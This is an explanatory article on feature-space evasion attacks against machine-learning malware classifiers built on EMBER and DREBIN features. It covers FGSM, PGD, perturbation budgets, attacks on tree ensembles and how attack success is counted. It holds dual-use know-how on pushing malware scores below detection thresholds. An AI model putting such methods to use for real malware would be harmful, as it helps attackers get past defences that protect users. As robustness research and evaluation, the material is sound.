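# Feature-space evasion of machine-learning malware classifiers: attack methods, budgets and success rates

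## How malware classifiers read files as tables of features

Malware is software that harms the users of the machines it runs on, for instance by stealing their data or locking their files for ransom. Antivirus programs have traditionally detected it by checking files for signatures, which are patterns from known threats. Many detectors now also use a machine-learning classifier, which learns from a large collection of files labelled "malware" or "benign" and then estimates the label of a new file.

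Evasion means changing a trained classifier's input so that it labels malware as benign. The input is usually a feature vector, a row of numbers computed from the file. In feature-space evasion, a laboratory form of the attack, the researcher edits this vector directly without producing a file.

### From a file to a row of numbers

Most classifiers in this literature depend on static analysis, which examines a file without running it, whereas dynamic analysis runs the file and records its behaviour. Anderson and Roth (2018) point out in *EMBER* that static malware detection is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can settle every case correctly. They still consider it an important layer of protection because it can stop a malicious file before it runs. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, describe static features as a key first line of defence because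 static analysis requires few resources.

Executables range from a few kilobytes to several gigabytes, but the usual models need the same number of inputs in the same order every time. A program called a feature extractor therefore computes a fixed list of measurements from each file, turning a collection of files into a table with one row per file and one column per feature. Two such tables recur throughout the research on evasion, and their differences are important to an attacker.

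EMBER describes Windows programs. These come in the Portable Executable (PE) format, which consists of headers followed by sections of code and data. Anderson and Roth's first version covered 1.1 million files and grouped its features into eight kinds. Five of them require software that parses the PE structure:

- general facts such as file size;
- header fields;
- the functions that the program imports from system libraries;
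- the functions that it exports;
- the size and entropy of each section (entropy measures how random the bytes look, and compression or encryption raises it).

The other three, which need no parsing, are a histogram of byte values, a histogram that pairs byte values with local entropy, and summary statistics on the file's readable text. Anderson and Roth give an example of a file with 33,334 bytes, 41 imports and 170 text strings that average about eight characters.

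Names are harder to put in a table than sizes, since nobody can list in advance every function that a program might import. EMBER uses feature hashing, in which a fixed formula assigns each name to one of a set number of bins, and each bin becomes a column. Imports take up 1,280 columns (256 for libraries and 1,024 for individual functions), more than half of the first version's 2,351. Two names can land in the same bin, so nobody can reliably tell from a changed bin which function it represents. The second version added features for the data directories, which are pointers in the header to tables elsewhere in the file. That brought the total to 2,381 columns, according to *Machine Learning for Detecting Malware in PE Files* (2022), and most of the experiments on EMBER use this number.

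The columns have very different scales, so researchers commonly rescale them before training a neural network. A file size can be tens of thousands of bytes or far more, while an entry in the byte histogram is a proportion below one. The columns also depend on one another. For example, the proportions in the byte histogram must add up to one, so an attack that raises one of them without lowering another produces a row that no file could have.

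DREBIN describes Android apps in columns of yes/no answers. In *Drebin*, Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014) designed it to run on a phone, where monitoring apps as they run would use too many resources. The extractor collects eight sets of text strings from each app. Four come from the manifest, a file that lists the hardware the app needs, the permissions it requests, the names of its components, and the system events it responds to. The other four come from the app's code: calls to restricted system functions, the permissions the app actually uses, calls that Arp and colleagues considered suspicious, and network addresses. Each distinct string found in the collection of apps becomes a column, with a 1 for every app that contains the string and a 0 for every app that doesn't. An app that sends expensive text messages would have a 1 for the permission to send SMS and another for telephony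 hardware.

Arp and colleagues obtained about 545,000 columns from 123,453 benign apps and 5,560 malicious ones. Each app contains only a tiny part of all the strings, so its row is sparse, meaning that almost all entries are 0. The table gains columns as the collection grows. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) used 1,461,078 columns from a more recent set of apps. Other researchers keep only the 10,000 or so most useful strings, but in the data of Herzog and colleagues, this shorter list kept a median of only 28% of an app's strings in the training year. Strings that first appear after training have no column, so they cannot affect the score.

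The difference between the two tables shapes the attacks. A researcher can move an EMBER feature by a small fraction of its range, much as one can slightly darken a pixel in a photograph. The smallest possible change to a DREBIN feature is a complete flip. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, argue that the idea of a small perturbation, inherited from image recognition, does not carry over to discrete features of this kind. (A perturbation is the difference between the changed feature vector and the original.)

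Both feature sets are old by the standards of malware, but researchers still use them. *A Unified Evaluation of Learning-Based Similarity Techniques for Malware Detection* (2026) uses EMBER. *Reassessing feature-based Android malware detection in a contemporary context* (2023) reports that DREBIN features extracted from newer apps remained competitive, though models built on system-function calls did better. EMBER also has a successor, *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), which contains more than 3.2 million files in six formats and lengthens the vector to 2,568 features.

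### Three kinds of model

The simplest model on such a table is linear. It gives each feature *i* a weight *w*ᵢ, multiplies the weight by the feature's value *x*ᵢ, and adds everything up with a constant *b*:

*f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

A positive weight pushes the score towards malware and a negative weight pushes it towards benign. DREBIN's original classifier is a linear support vector machine, a model trained to find the boundary that separates the two classes with the widest margin. With yes/no features, the score is calculated by adding the weights of the strings the app contains, which makes the result easy to explain. For a malware family called FakeInstaller, the largest contributions came from a call that sends text messages (1.12) and the permission to do so (0.84). An attacker can leave such features in place and still outweigh them by adding enough features with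 negative weights.

Small neural networks begin much like linear models. Herzog and colleagues show that the first layer of a standard network on DREBIN features adds up a learned list of numbers for each string present, whereas a linear model adds up a single weight for each. Later layers combine these sums non-linearly. DeepDrebin, a frequently used example, has two hidden layers of 200 units each. Its score varies smoothly enough for a researcher to compute a gradient, which measures how the score responds to a slight change in each feature.

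Tree ensembles instead add up numbers from many decision trees. Each tree tests one feature at a time against a cut-off and follows the branches to a leaf, which holds a number. Anderson and Roth's baseline for EMBER has 100 trees with 31 leaves each. The ensemble's score changes only when a feature crosses a cut-off, so its slope, or gradient, is zero almost everywhere, and gradient-based attacks can't use it directly. Attackers may still evade the classifier by searching without gradients or by using gradients from another model.

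Decision trees trained on hand-made features were also hard to beat when EMBER appeared. Anderson and Roth compared their tree baseline with MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes. With the false alarm rate below 0.1%, the trees detected about 93% of the malware and MalConv 92.2%, although MalConv had roughly a million adjustable parameters and the trees fewer than 10,000.

### The score and the threshold

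All of these models output a malware score. The detector labels a file as malware if its score is at or above a decision threshold *t*, and as benign otherwise. Lowering *t* catches more malware but also flags more benign files. The detection rate is the share of malware that the detector labels correctly, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign files that it labels as malware.

Anderson and Roth's baseline shows the trade-off between detecting malware and avoiding false alarms. At a threshold of 0.871, on a scale from 0 to 1, it detected just under 93% of malware with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Allowing a false-positive rate of up to 1% raised detection above 98%. That increase in false positives matters because benign files vastly outnumber malicious ones on an ordinary computer. On a machine with 100,000 harmless files, a 1% rate would mean 1,000 false alarms, compared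 with 100 at 0.1%. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues list the consequences as annoyed users, slower systems and needlessly blocked apps.

The acceptable false-positive rate depends on the setting. Arp and colleagues accepted 1% for DREBIN, reasoning that the average American smartphone held only 41 apps in 2012. DREBIN detected 94% of the malware at that rate. Joyce and colleagues write that many detection tasks need a rate below 0.1%. Measuring such a low rate takes a lot of data, because 0.1% of 1,000 benign test files is a single error.

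These detection rates also depend on the choice of test files. Anderson and Roth labelled a file as malware only if more than 40 antivirus engines had flagged it, and they call their dataset relatively easy for that reason. Joyce and colleagues therefore added 6,315 malicious files that every engine had missed at first, and their benchmark models were much worse at detecting those.

An attack evades the classifier when it brings a malicious file's score below the threshold *t*. If *t* is 0.871, a malicious file that scores 0.86 counts as benign, even though its score leans heavily towards malware. A stricter limit on false positives raises the threshold, so the attacker has to lower the score by less. Two studies can therefore report different success rates for the same attack on the same model if they use different thresholds.

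### What it means to target the benign label

Research on image recognition distinguishes untargeted attacks, which succeed if the classifier gives any wrong label, from targeted attacks, which must produce a particular wrong label, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat. The attacks studied in malware research are normally targeted, because the attacker wants the label "benign". Making a harmless file look malicious is a different kind of attack that disrupts the service.

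With only two labels, there is little difference between moving away from the correct label and moving towards the desired one. Training uses a loss, a number that is large when the model's output doesn't match a given label. Let *p* be the model's probability that the file is malware. The usual loss is −log *p* for the label "malware" and −log(1 − *p*) for the label "benign". An attacker can raise the first loss to move away from "malware" or lower the second to move towards "benign", and both require *p* to fall.

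The gradients confirm that raising the malware loss and lowering the benign loss move a file in the same direction in feature space. Suppose the model computes *p*, the probability that the file is malware, from a raw score *z* through the standard logistic function, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). As *z* increases, the malware loss changes at the rate −(1 − *p*) and the benign loss at the rate *p*, so both attacks push *z* down. Only the size of the gradient differs. If the detector is 99% sure that the file is malware, the size of this rate is 0.01 for the malware loss and 0.99 for the benign loss. A method that uses only the sign of the gradient takes identical steps with either loss, unless the model is so confident that the computer rounds the smaller gradient to zero.

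Some authors use "targeted" in another sense. In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) call an attack targeted if a specific malicious sample has to evade detection, perhaps to infect a specific device, and indiscriminate if any sample will do.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients directly. Few real attackers have this knowledge. Researchers study the case to test detectors against the worst adversary, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST. Demontis and colleagues likewise treat perfect knowledge as an upper bound on the damage. But the bound holds only if the attack uses that knowledge well. An attacker can find the most damaging changes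 against a linear model with yes/no features by sorting the weights. Neural networks have no such shortcut, so a weak white-box attack can make a vulnerable model look robust.

An attacker with query access cannot inspect the model but can submit inputs and observe the results. Some systems return a score, so the attacker can tell whether a change helped even when the label stays the same. Others return only the label. Vassilev and colleagues call both kinds of access black-box, while Rosenberg and colleagues call access to scores gray-box, so these terms don't reliably show what access a study assumed.

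In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a surrogate model, computes a white-box attack on it and then tries the result on the real target. This can work because models trained for the same task often have similar boundaries between the classes.

An attacker in a feature-space experiment also has to know which features the detector uses to edit the feature vector. An outsider who can only submit files to a detector may not know which features it uses.

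### Editing the row or editing the file

Feature space is the set of all possible feature vectors, and problem space is the set of actual files. If *z* is a file and Φ is the feature extractor, the detector classifies *x* = Φ(*z*). A feature-space attack directly replaces *x* with a new vector *x*′. A problem-space attack has to produce a new file *z*′ that still works and does its harm, and the detector classifies Φ(*z*′).

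The second task is much harder. Rosenberg and colleagues observe that almost any change to a pixel leaves a valid picture, whereas one wrong byte can crash a program. Some features cannot change without breaking the malware's function. For example, an Android app built to track people needs permission to read their location. Many vectors in feature space correspond to no working file, so Herzog and colleagues regard feature-space attacks as only a theoretical upper bound on what a real attacker could do. Experiments are needed to measure how far real attacks fall below that bound.

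Researchers accept the limitation mainly for practical reasons. Changing numbers in a table is much easier than rebuilding thousands of programs and checking that each still runs. Anyone with the same public table and the same model can repeat the experiment. Researchers also don't need live malware, which is dangerous to share, or large collections of benign software, which is often copyrighted. Anderson and Roth released features instead of files to avoid both problems, and they listed research on attacks and defences among the intended uses. In *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021) could train their defences on EMBER's table alone, but they had to obtain the original malware elsewhere to test those defences against modified programs.

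## Gradient attacks and the budgets that limit them

For a model with a gradient, a feature-space attack is a maximisation problem: among all the changes that the rules allow, find the one that raises the model's loss the most. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

max *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*) over all *δ* in *S*

Here *x* is the malware's feature vector, *y* is its true label, *δ* is the perturbation, and *L* is the loss for that label. *S* is the set of perturbations that the budget permits. The same expression appears in adversarial training, a defence that trains the model on perturbed examples, adjusting its parameters to make this maximum small on average.

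The loss of a neural network usually has many peaks within *S*, so an attacker can rarely be sure they have found the highest one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that none of the methods they describe is certain to cause an error. An attack therefore gives a lower bound on the damage the budget permits. If it fails, the budget may be too small or the search too weak, and the success rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

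### One step: FGSM

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) for image classifiers:

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*, *y*))

The gradient ∇ₓ*L* gives the slope of the loss with respect to each feature, and the sign function reduces each slope to +1, −1 or, where the slope is zero, 0. The budget *ε* is the largest change allowed to any one feature. FGSM computes the gradient once and then moves every feature with a nonzero slope up or down by the full *ε*.

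The attack can discard the sizes of the slopes because this kind of budget limits each feature separately. Over a short distance, the loss changes by roughly the sum of *g*ᵢ*δ*ᵢ, where *g*ᵢ is the slope for feature *i* and *δ*ᵢ is the change to that feature. Each *δ*ᵢ can lie anywhere between −*ε* and *ε*, regardless of the changes to other features, so each term is largest when *δ*ᵢ = *ε* · sign(*g*ᵢ), even if the slope is small.

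A linear classifier might score files as 2*a* − *b* + 0.5*c* − 1, where a positive score means malware. A file with *a* = 1, *b* = 0 and *c* = 1 then scores 1.5. To lower the score, the attacker reduces *a* and *c*, which have positive weights, and raises *b*. A budget of 0.3 per feature gives the vector (0.7, 0.3, 0.7) and a score of 0.45, so the model still detects the file. A budget of 0.5 gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and a score of −0.25, so the file evades detection. A budget of *ε* per feature lowers the score by *ε* times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 3.5*ε* here. The attack therefore needs a budget just above 1.5/3.5, or about 0.43.

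No other perturbation within the same budget lowers this score further, because a linear score has the same slope everywhere. For the same reason, taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each one would end at the same point. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore call FGSM exact for logistic regression, which passes a linear score through the logistic function. Their logistic regression model had a 1.6% error rate in telling handwritten 3s from 7s. FGSM with a budget of 0.25, on pixel values between 0 and 1, raised the error rate to 99%.

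Small changes to many features can add up to a large change in a model's score. If a linear model has *n* features, the average size of its weights is *m*, and each feature can change by at most *ε* (the budget), the score can shift by up to *εmn*. With EMBER's 2,381 features, an average weight of 0.01 and a budget of 0.1, the shift would be about 2.4. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel one another out. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), which compares attacks on eleven tabular datasets, includes random noise as a baseline to show how much of an attack's effect comes from choosing the direction of the changes.

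### Repeated steps: iterative FGSM and PGD

FGSM may overshoot when a neural network's score curves. Suppose the score depends on one feature and equals 10(*a* − 0.7)² − 0.5. At *a* = 1 the score is 0.4 and the slope is positive, so the attack lowers *a*. With a budget of 0.6, FGSM jumps to *a* = 0.4, where the score is still 0.4. An attack that takes steps of 0.1 lowers the score to −0.1 after one step and −0.5 after three. It then stops at *a* = 0.7 because the slope there is zero.

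FGSM would have succeeded here with a budget of only 0.3. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the worst case can't become milder as the budget grows. If a white-box attack's success rate falls noticeably at larger budgets, its search is missing perturbations that would work.

Kurakin and colleagues proposed the obvious remedy, which they named the basic iterative method:

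*x*⁽⁰⁾ = *x*

*x*⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = clip(*x*⁽ᵏ⁾ + *α* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*⁽ᵏ⁾, *y*)))

The superscript counts the steps, and *α* is the step size, normally smaller than *ε*. The attack starts at the original vector and computes a new gradient after each step. Clipping keeps every feature within *ε* of its original value by replacing the current value *v* of feature *i* with min(*x*ᵢ + *ε*, max(*x*ᵢ − *ε*, *v*)). It also keeps each feature within its valid range, such as 0 to 255 for a pixel.

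An iterative attack needs enough steps to use its budget. Kurakin and colleagues changed pixels by 1 per step and set the number of steps to the smaller of *ε* + 4 and 1.25*ε*, which gives 20 steps when the budget *ε* is 16. On 50,000 images, their iterative attack produced better adversarial examples than FGSM at budgets below 48, but raising the budget beyond 48 did not improve its results further.

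Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the more general method. In the form that Mądry and colleagues use, it is

*x*⁽⁰⁾ = a random point in *x* + *S*

*x*⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π(*x*⁽ᵏ⁾ + *α* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*⁽ᵏ⁾, *y*)))

where *x* + *S* contains every vector that the attacker can reach with a permitted perturbation. (The attack climbs the loss, despite the word "descent", which refers to the negative of the loss.) The symbol Π stands for projection, which replaces a point outside the permitted region with the nearest point inside it.

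If the budget limits each feature separately, projection finds the nearest permitted point by clipping each feature's change to its limit. With a limit of 0.5 per feature, the perturbation (−0.8, 0.2, −0.1) becomes (−0.5, 0.2, −0.1), since only the first change exceeds the limit. If the budget instead limits the perturbation's straight-line length to 0.5, projection shrinks all three changes by the same factor, giving about (−0.48, 0.12, −0.06).

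The random start helps because the gradient at the original vector may be close to zero, or may lead to a low peak in the loss when a higher one lies elsewhere in the permitted region. A researcher can also run the attack from several random points and keep the best result. In tests on two image datasets, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points for each of five images. The final losses were tightly concentrated, although the peaks lay far apart. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher peaks than PGD does.

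That evidence comes from images with one uniform budget. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) studied tables whose features must satisfy rules, such as one count never exceeding another. They started their gradient attack from both the original vector and a random one, partly because an attack can get stuck among vectors that break the rules, and found that the two starts complemented each other.

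Authors use the names of these methods loosely. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, gives "Iterative FGSM" and "I-FGSM" as other names for the basic iterative method. Mądry and colleagues describe FGSM with several steps as essentially PGD. Under a limit on each feature, the two methods do use the same update, because clipping is the projection. The remaining difference is the starting point, which is part of how He and colleagues distinguish the methods. But Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, define PGD as starting from the original vector, which makes it the same as iterative FGSM, while their own variant for tabular data starts at a random point. Erdemir and colleagues use the name PGD for an attack that steps along the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, rather than along its signs.

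The terms are clearest when "iterative FGSM" refers to repeated gradient-sign steps that start at the original feature vector and limit the change to each feature. "PGD" is then the broader term for any method that projects back into the allowed region after each gradient step, usually from a random start. Few papers follow this distinction, so comparing two PGD results requires checking the starting point and step rule used in each.

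### One limit for every feature, and the need to rescale

The formulas above use a uniform budget, a single maximum change *ε* for all features, written as ‖*δ*‖∞ ≤ *ε* and called a max-norm or L∞ limit. It suits images, where every pixel has the same scale and a small enough change is invisible. For example, Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.007 in one demonstration, which matched the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

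A single budget for all features makes little sense when the features are raw file measurements. A budget of 0.1 would allow the file size to grow by a tenth of a byte, which is impossible, and would also allow a tenth of the file's bytes to change from one value to another, which is a very large change.

The three-feature example shows how much the units matter. If *a* is recorded in thousandths, its value becomes 1,000 and its weight becomes 0.002, and the model still computes the same score for every file. But the same uniform budget of 0.5 now allows only a trivial change to *a*. The lowest score the attacker can reach rises from −0.25 to 0.749, so the model now detects the file that previously evaded it.

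Researchers therefore rescale the features first. Min-max scaling maps the smallest value in the data to 0 and the largest to 1, so a budget of 0.1 means a tenth of the observed range. Standardisation subtracts the feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so the same budget means a tenth of a standard deviation. Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, standardised 30 features of Windows programs for this purpose. Ben-Tov and colleagues get the effect of min-max scaling by giving each numerical feature a limit of *ε* times its range.

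The same numerical budget allows different amounts of change under min-max scaling and standardisation. For a feature with values spread evenly over its range, a tenth of the range is about 0.35 standard deviations, so a min-max budget of 0.1 is three and a half times as large as a standardised one. The problem is worse for features with uneven values. A single program of several gigabytes in the training data stretches the range of file sizes so far that a tenth of it exceeds the size of most programs. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* that equal changes matter more to features with a narrow distribution, so they measure changes in standard deviations.

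Rescaling makes a uniform budget consistent across features, but not realistic. People don't view malware feature vectors as they do photographs, so invisibility can't justify a particular *ε*. Ben-Tov and colleagues use perturbation size as a proxy for the attacker's effort. This is a rough approximation at best for malware features, because a change of a tenth of the range may take no work for one feature and be impossible for another.

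### Separate limits, locked features and one-way changes

A per-feature budget replaces the single *ε* with a lower limit *l*ᵢ and an upper limit *u*ᵢ for each feature, so that *l*ᵢ ≤ *δ*ᵢ ≤ *u*ᵢ. Projection clips each coordinate to its own limits. The uniform budget is the special case in which every feature has the limits −*ε* and *ε*.

Setting both limits to zero locks a feature. If the malware in the example needs *a* to function, the attacker may change only *b* and *c*. With a budget of 0.5, the vector becomes (1, 0.5, 0.5) and the score is 0.75, so the model detects the file. The same nominal budget gave a score of −0.25 when the attacker could also change *a*. Locking *a* prevents evasion here because *a* carries more than half the total weight.

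If only one of a feature's limits is set to zero, the feature can change in only one direction. A lower limit of zero allows only increases, which suits malware because its authors can often add material to a program more safely than they can remove it. If all three features in the example could only increase, the attacker could lower the score only by raising *b*. A budget of 0.5 would then leave the score at 1.0, and even raising *b* to 1 would leave it at 0.5.

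In security data, some features often have a budget of zero, and others can change in only one direction. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) includes a 756-feature dataset of network traffic from infected computers. The attacker can change 432 of the features but cannot lower the number of connections. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) lets a fraudster alter the details of a transaction or an application but not credit bureau records.

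An attack budget can partly restrict a feature instead of locking it or leaving it free. Researchers can also derive these limits from data, as Erdemir and colleagues did for Windows programs. They multiply the change in each feature by a weight before measuring the perturbation, so under a budget of *ε*, a feature with weight *w* can change by at most *ε*/*w*.

Limits on single features cannot express relations between features, such as the fixed total of a byte histogram. Simonetto and colleagues therefore allow only perturbations that stay within the budget and produce a vector that satisfies the dataset's rules. Their attack subtracts a penalty from the loss when a vector breaks a rule, and after each step it recalculates any feature that is determined by others.

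The alternative is to attack without enforcing the rules and discard invalid results afterwards. Zeng and colleagues compared the two approaches on loan applications, using the same model and budget. Discarding invalid results left an average of 3.7 valid applications that changed the model's answer, which on its own would suggest the model was nearly immune. Enforcing the rules and the locked features during the attack produced an average of 2,832.3.

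### Limits on total distance and on the number of changes

Unlike a uniform budget, a distance budget limits the combined change to all features, so changing one feature leaves less room to change the others. The most common distance budget limits the L2, or straight-line, distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes.

Because the features share an L2 budget, the best attack on a linear model changes each feature in proportion to its weight. In the example, the score then falls by *ε* times the square root of 2² + 1² + 0.5², or about 2.29*ε*. An L2 budget of 0.5 leaves a score of about 0.35, so the model detects the file, which evaded detection under a uniform budget of 0.5. To evade detection here, the attacker needs an L2 distance slightly over 0.65, with most of the change made to *a*.

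The difference between an L2 budget and a uniform budget of the same size grows with the number of features. If all *n* features change by *ε*, the L2 distance is *ε* times the square root of *n*. A uniform budget of 0.1 on EMBER's 2,381 columns allows an L2 distance of almost 4.9, so it restricts an attacker far less than an L2 budget of 0.1 does.

An L2 budget also requires a different kind of step in a gradient attack. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes a one-step variant of FGSM that divides the gradient by its L2 norm instead of taking the sign of each component. Each feature then changes in proportion to its gradient, which matters because all features share one budget.

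A count budget, or L0 limit, restricts how many features can change, regardless of the size of each change. If the attacker in the example may change only one feature and all values must stay between 0 and 1, setting *a* to 0 gives a score of −0.5 and evades detection. Changing only *b* or only *c* is not enough. Count budgets are the natural choice for yes/no features.

Ben-Tov and colleagues point out that max-norm and L2 limits allow an attack to alter every feature a little, while a limit on the number of altered features allows a few to take extreme values. Their attack first limits the change to each numerical feature, then reduces the number of altered features by repeatedly freezing the one that contributes least and running the attack again.

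The budgets described so far limit how much an attacker may change, and the attacker does as much damage as possible within that limit. Some attacks instead look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. He et al. define the first kind as bounded and the second as unbounded, but later in the paper they list FGSM and PGD as unbounded. Both are bounded under those definitions, because their formulas keep the perturbation within a fixed *ε*.

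### Why tree ensembles defeat the gradient

Every method described so far fails at its first step against a tree ensemble, because the ensemble's slope is zero almost everywhere. For example, suppose a tree adds 1 to the malware score if a feature exceeds 0.6 and subtracts 1 otherwise. If the feature is at 0.9, lowering it by 0.3 would change the tree's output from 1 to -1. But the slope at 0.9 is zero, so FGSM and iterative FGSM both return the original vector. PGD may start from a different random point, but the slope is zero there too.

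Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020) write in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* that most efficient attacks don't apply to tree ensembles because these models have no gradient.

A careless researcher could mistake this failure for a perfect defence. Zeng and colleagues ran their gradient attack on XGBoost, a widely used tree ensemble, but treated the resulting scores as those of an unattacked model and judged the trees by other attacks, which did work. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports that adversarial examples fool tree models as easily as neural networks.

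*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of security classifiers, shows that testing with the wrong attack can make a model look much more robust than it is. On a phishing dataset, XGBoost had a robustness score of 0.977 against an attack that estimates gradients by making small changes to the input. Such changes rarely cross a cut-off in the model's trees, so the estimated gradient is usually zero, like the true one. Against Square Attack, a random search guided by the model's output score, XGBoost's robustness score was 0.372. Retraining on examples from Square Attack raised that score to 0.755.

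An attacker with full knowledge of the trees can search their structure directly. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) translated the trees into an optimisation problem and solved it exactly to find the nearest vector with a different label. Random forests and boosted trees were both extremely susceptible on a digit recognition task. Because the exact computation is slow, Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a search that moves between neighbouring combinations of leaves. This search can be thousands of times faster, but it does not guarantee the nearest vector.

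### How recent benchmarks set budgets and steps

Gradient attacks in recent studies of tabular models usually run for ten steps, but their other settings mostly differ. The table lists the main settings for each study.

| Study | What the budget limits | Size of the budget | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simonetto and colleagues, *TabularBench* | L2 distance | 0.5; also 0.25, 1 and 5 | 10; also 5, 20 and 100 |
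| Ben-Tov and colleagues | Change per numerical feature, as a share of its range | 1/30 | 100 steps of *ε*/100 |
| He and colleagues, *TabAttackBench* | Change per feature after min-max scaling | Seven values from 0.01 to 1 | 10 steps of *ε*/10 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Change per feature after processing, with numerical features standardised | 0.1 | 10 |
| Alevcan and colleagues | Change per feature after standardisation | Eight values from 0.01 to 0.20 | 10 steps of *ε*/4 |

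Reporting several budgets is more informative than reporting one because it shows where a model begins to fail. He et al. test budgets from 0, which gives the accuracy without an attack, to 1, which lets a numerical feature take any value in its observed range and so hardly limits the attack. On two of their datasets, attacks needed larger budgets to reach the same success rate against models built on transformers, a type of neural network, than against simpler models, a difference that a single budget could have missed.

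The number and size of the steps deserve as much attention as *ε*. Ten steps of *ε*/10 move a feature by at most *ε*, just enough to take it from its original value to the edge of the permitted range. From a random start, the feature may have to move up to 2*ε*, the full width of the range. On a linear model, PGD with these steps and a random start would achieve on average three quarters of the shift that FGSM achieves in one step. Alevcan and colleagues' ten steps of *ε*/4 add up to 2.5*ε*, which is enough from any starting point. If FGSM slightly outperforms PGD in a benchmark, PGD's step size may therefore be the reason.

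A budget also needs to be judged against the number of features. *TabularBench* includes a malware dataset with 24,222 features of Windows programs. Under the benchmark's L2 budget of 0.5, no model's accuracy fell by more than two percentage points, and Simonetto and colleagues called all of the models completely robust. Spread evenly, that budget lets each feature change by only about 0.003. An attacker could concentrate the change on a few features, but rules that tie most of the features together make this harder. The result therefore shows only that the models withstand this attack at this budget.

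In the same benchmark, an adversarially trained TabNet network kept 91.8% accuracy on malicious addresses in a phishing dataset at a budget of 0.5, but its accuracy fell to 0% at a budget of 5. A defender must also choose a budget for training, and an attacker may exceed it. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) allow for this in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* by training their defences with a budget of 0.3 and testing them with 0.5.

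The choice of attack can decide the outcome even when the budget is the same. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto and colleagues compared an older gradient attack, which shrinks its steps on a fixed schedule, with their new one, which shrinks them when progress stalls. With an L2 budget of 0.5, the older attack reduced one network's accuracy on the phishing data from 93.6% to 91.9%, while the new one reduced it to 10.9%. The step size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the new attack also adds momentum, uses a second starting point and repairs broken rules.

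On the network-traffic data, where hundreds of rules link the features, even the improved gradient attack did not lower TabNet's accuracy of 96.1%. *TabularBench* combined the attack with a gradient-free evolutionary search at the same budget, and the accuracy of a TabNet model on that data fell to 0%.

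## How attack success is counted

Most attacks leave the classifier with some accuracy, and the published figures then depend on which samples the researchers include. An accuracy of 0% under attack, like TabNet's on the network-traffic data, means the same thing under any counting method. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) noted in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that papers differ on whether an attack can count as a success only if the model classified the original input correctly.

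### One experiment, several numbers

Suppose a detector catches 900 of 1,000 malware samples before an attack and 360 after it, and the 100 samples it first missed stay undetected. The attack has therefore turned 540 detected samples into missed ones.

The attack success rate (ASR) is these 540 divided by the 900 samples detected before the attack, or 60%. Herzog and colleagues count this way, and *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a study of image classifiers, likewise divides by the number of correctly classified inputs. This keeps samples the detector had already missed from inflating the attack's score.

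The evasion rate over all malware is the share of all 1,000 samples that the detector misses after the attack. Here it misses 640, or 64%, including the 100 it missed before the attack. Authors use the term "evasion rate" inconsistently. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) divides the number of adversarial files that get past the detector by the total number of adversarial files. This equals the evasion rate over all malware if the researchers attacked every sample, but the ASR if they attacked only the detected ones.

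The detection rate under attack is 360 out of 1,000, or 36%, down 54 percentage points from 90%. In *Feature Importance Guided Attack, a Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack for Tabular Datasets*, Gressel, Hegde and colleagues (2021) define the success rate as this drop divided by the original detection rate. (They call the detection rate "recall".) In the example, the result is 54/90, or 60%, the same as the ASR.

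| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ASR | 540 newly missed / 900 detected before | 60% |
| Evasion rate over all malware | 640 missed after / 1,000 | 64% |
| Detection rate under attack | 360 detected after / 1,000 | 36% |
| Fall in detection rate | 90% − 36% | 54 points |
| Relative drop in recall | 54 / 90 | 60% |
| Overall error rate with 1,000 benign files, 20 of them misclassified | (640 + 20) / 2,000 | 33% |

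Let *R*₀ be the detection rate before the attack, *R*₁ the rate after it and *A* the ASR, all as fractions. As long as no missed sample becomes detected, the conversions are

*R*₁ = *R*₀(1 − *A*)

evasion rate = 1 − *R*₁

*A* = (*R*₀ − *R*₁)/*R*₀

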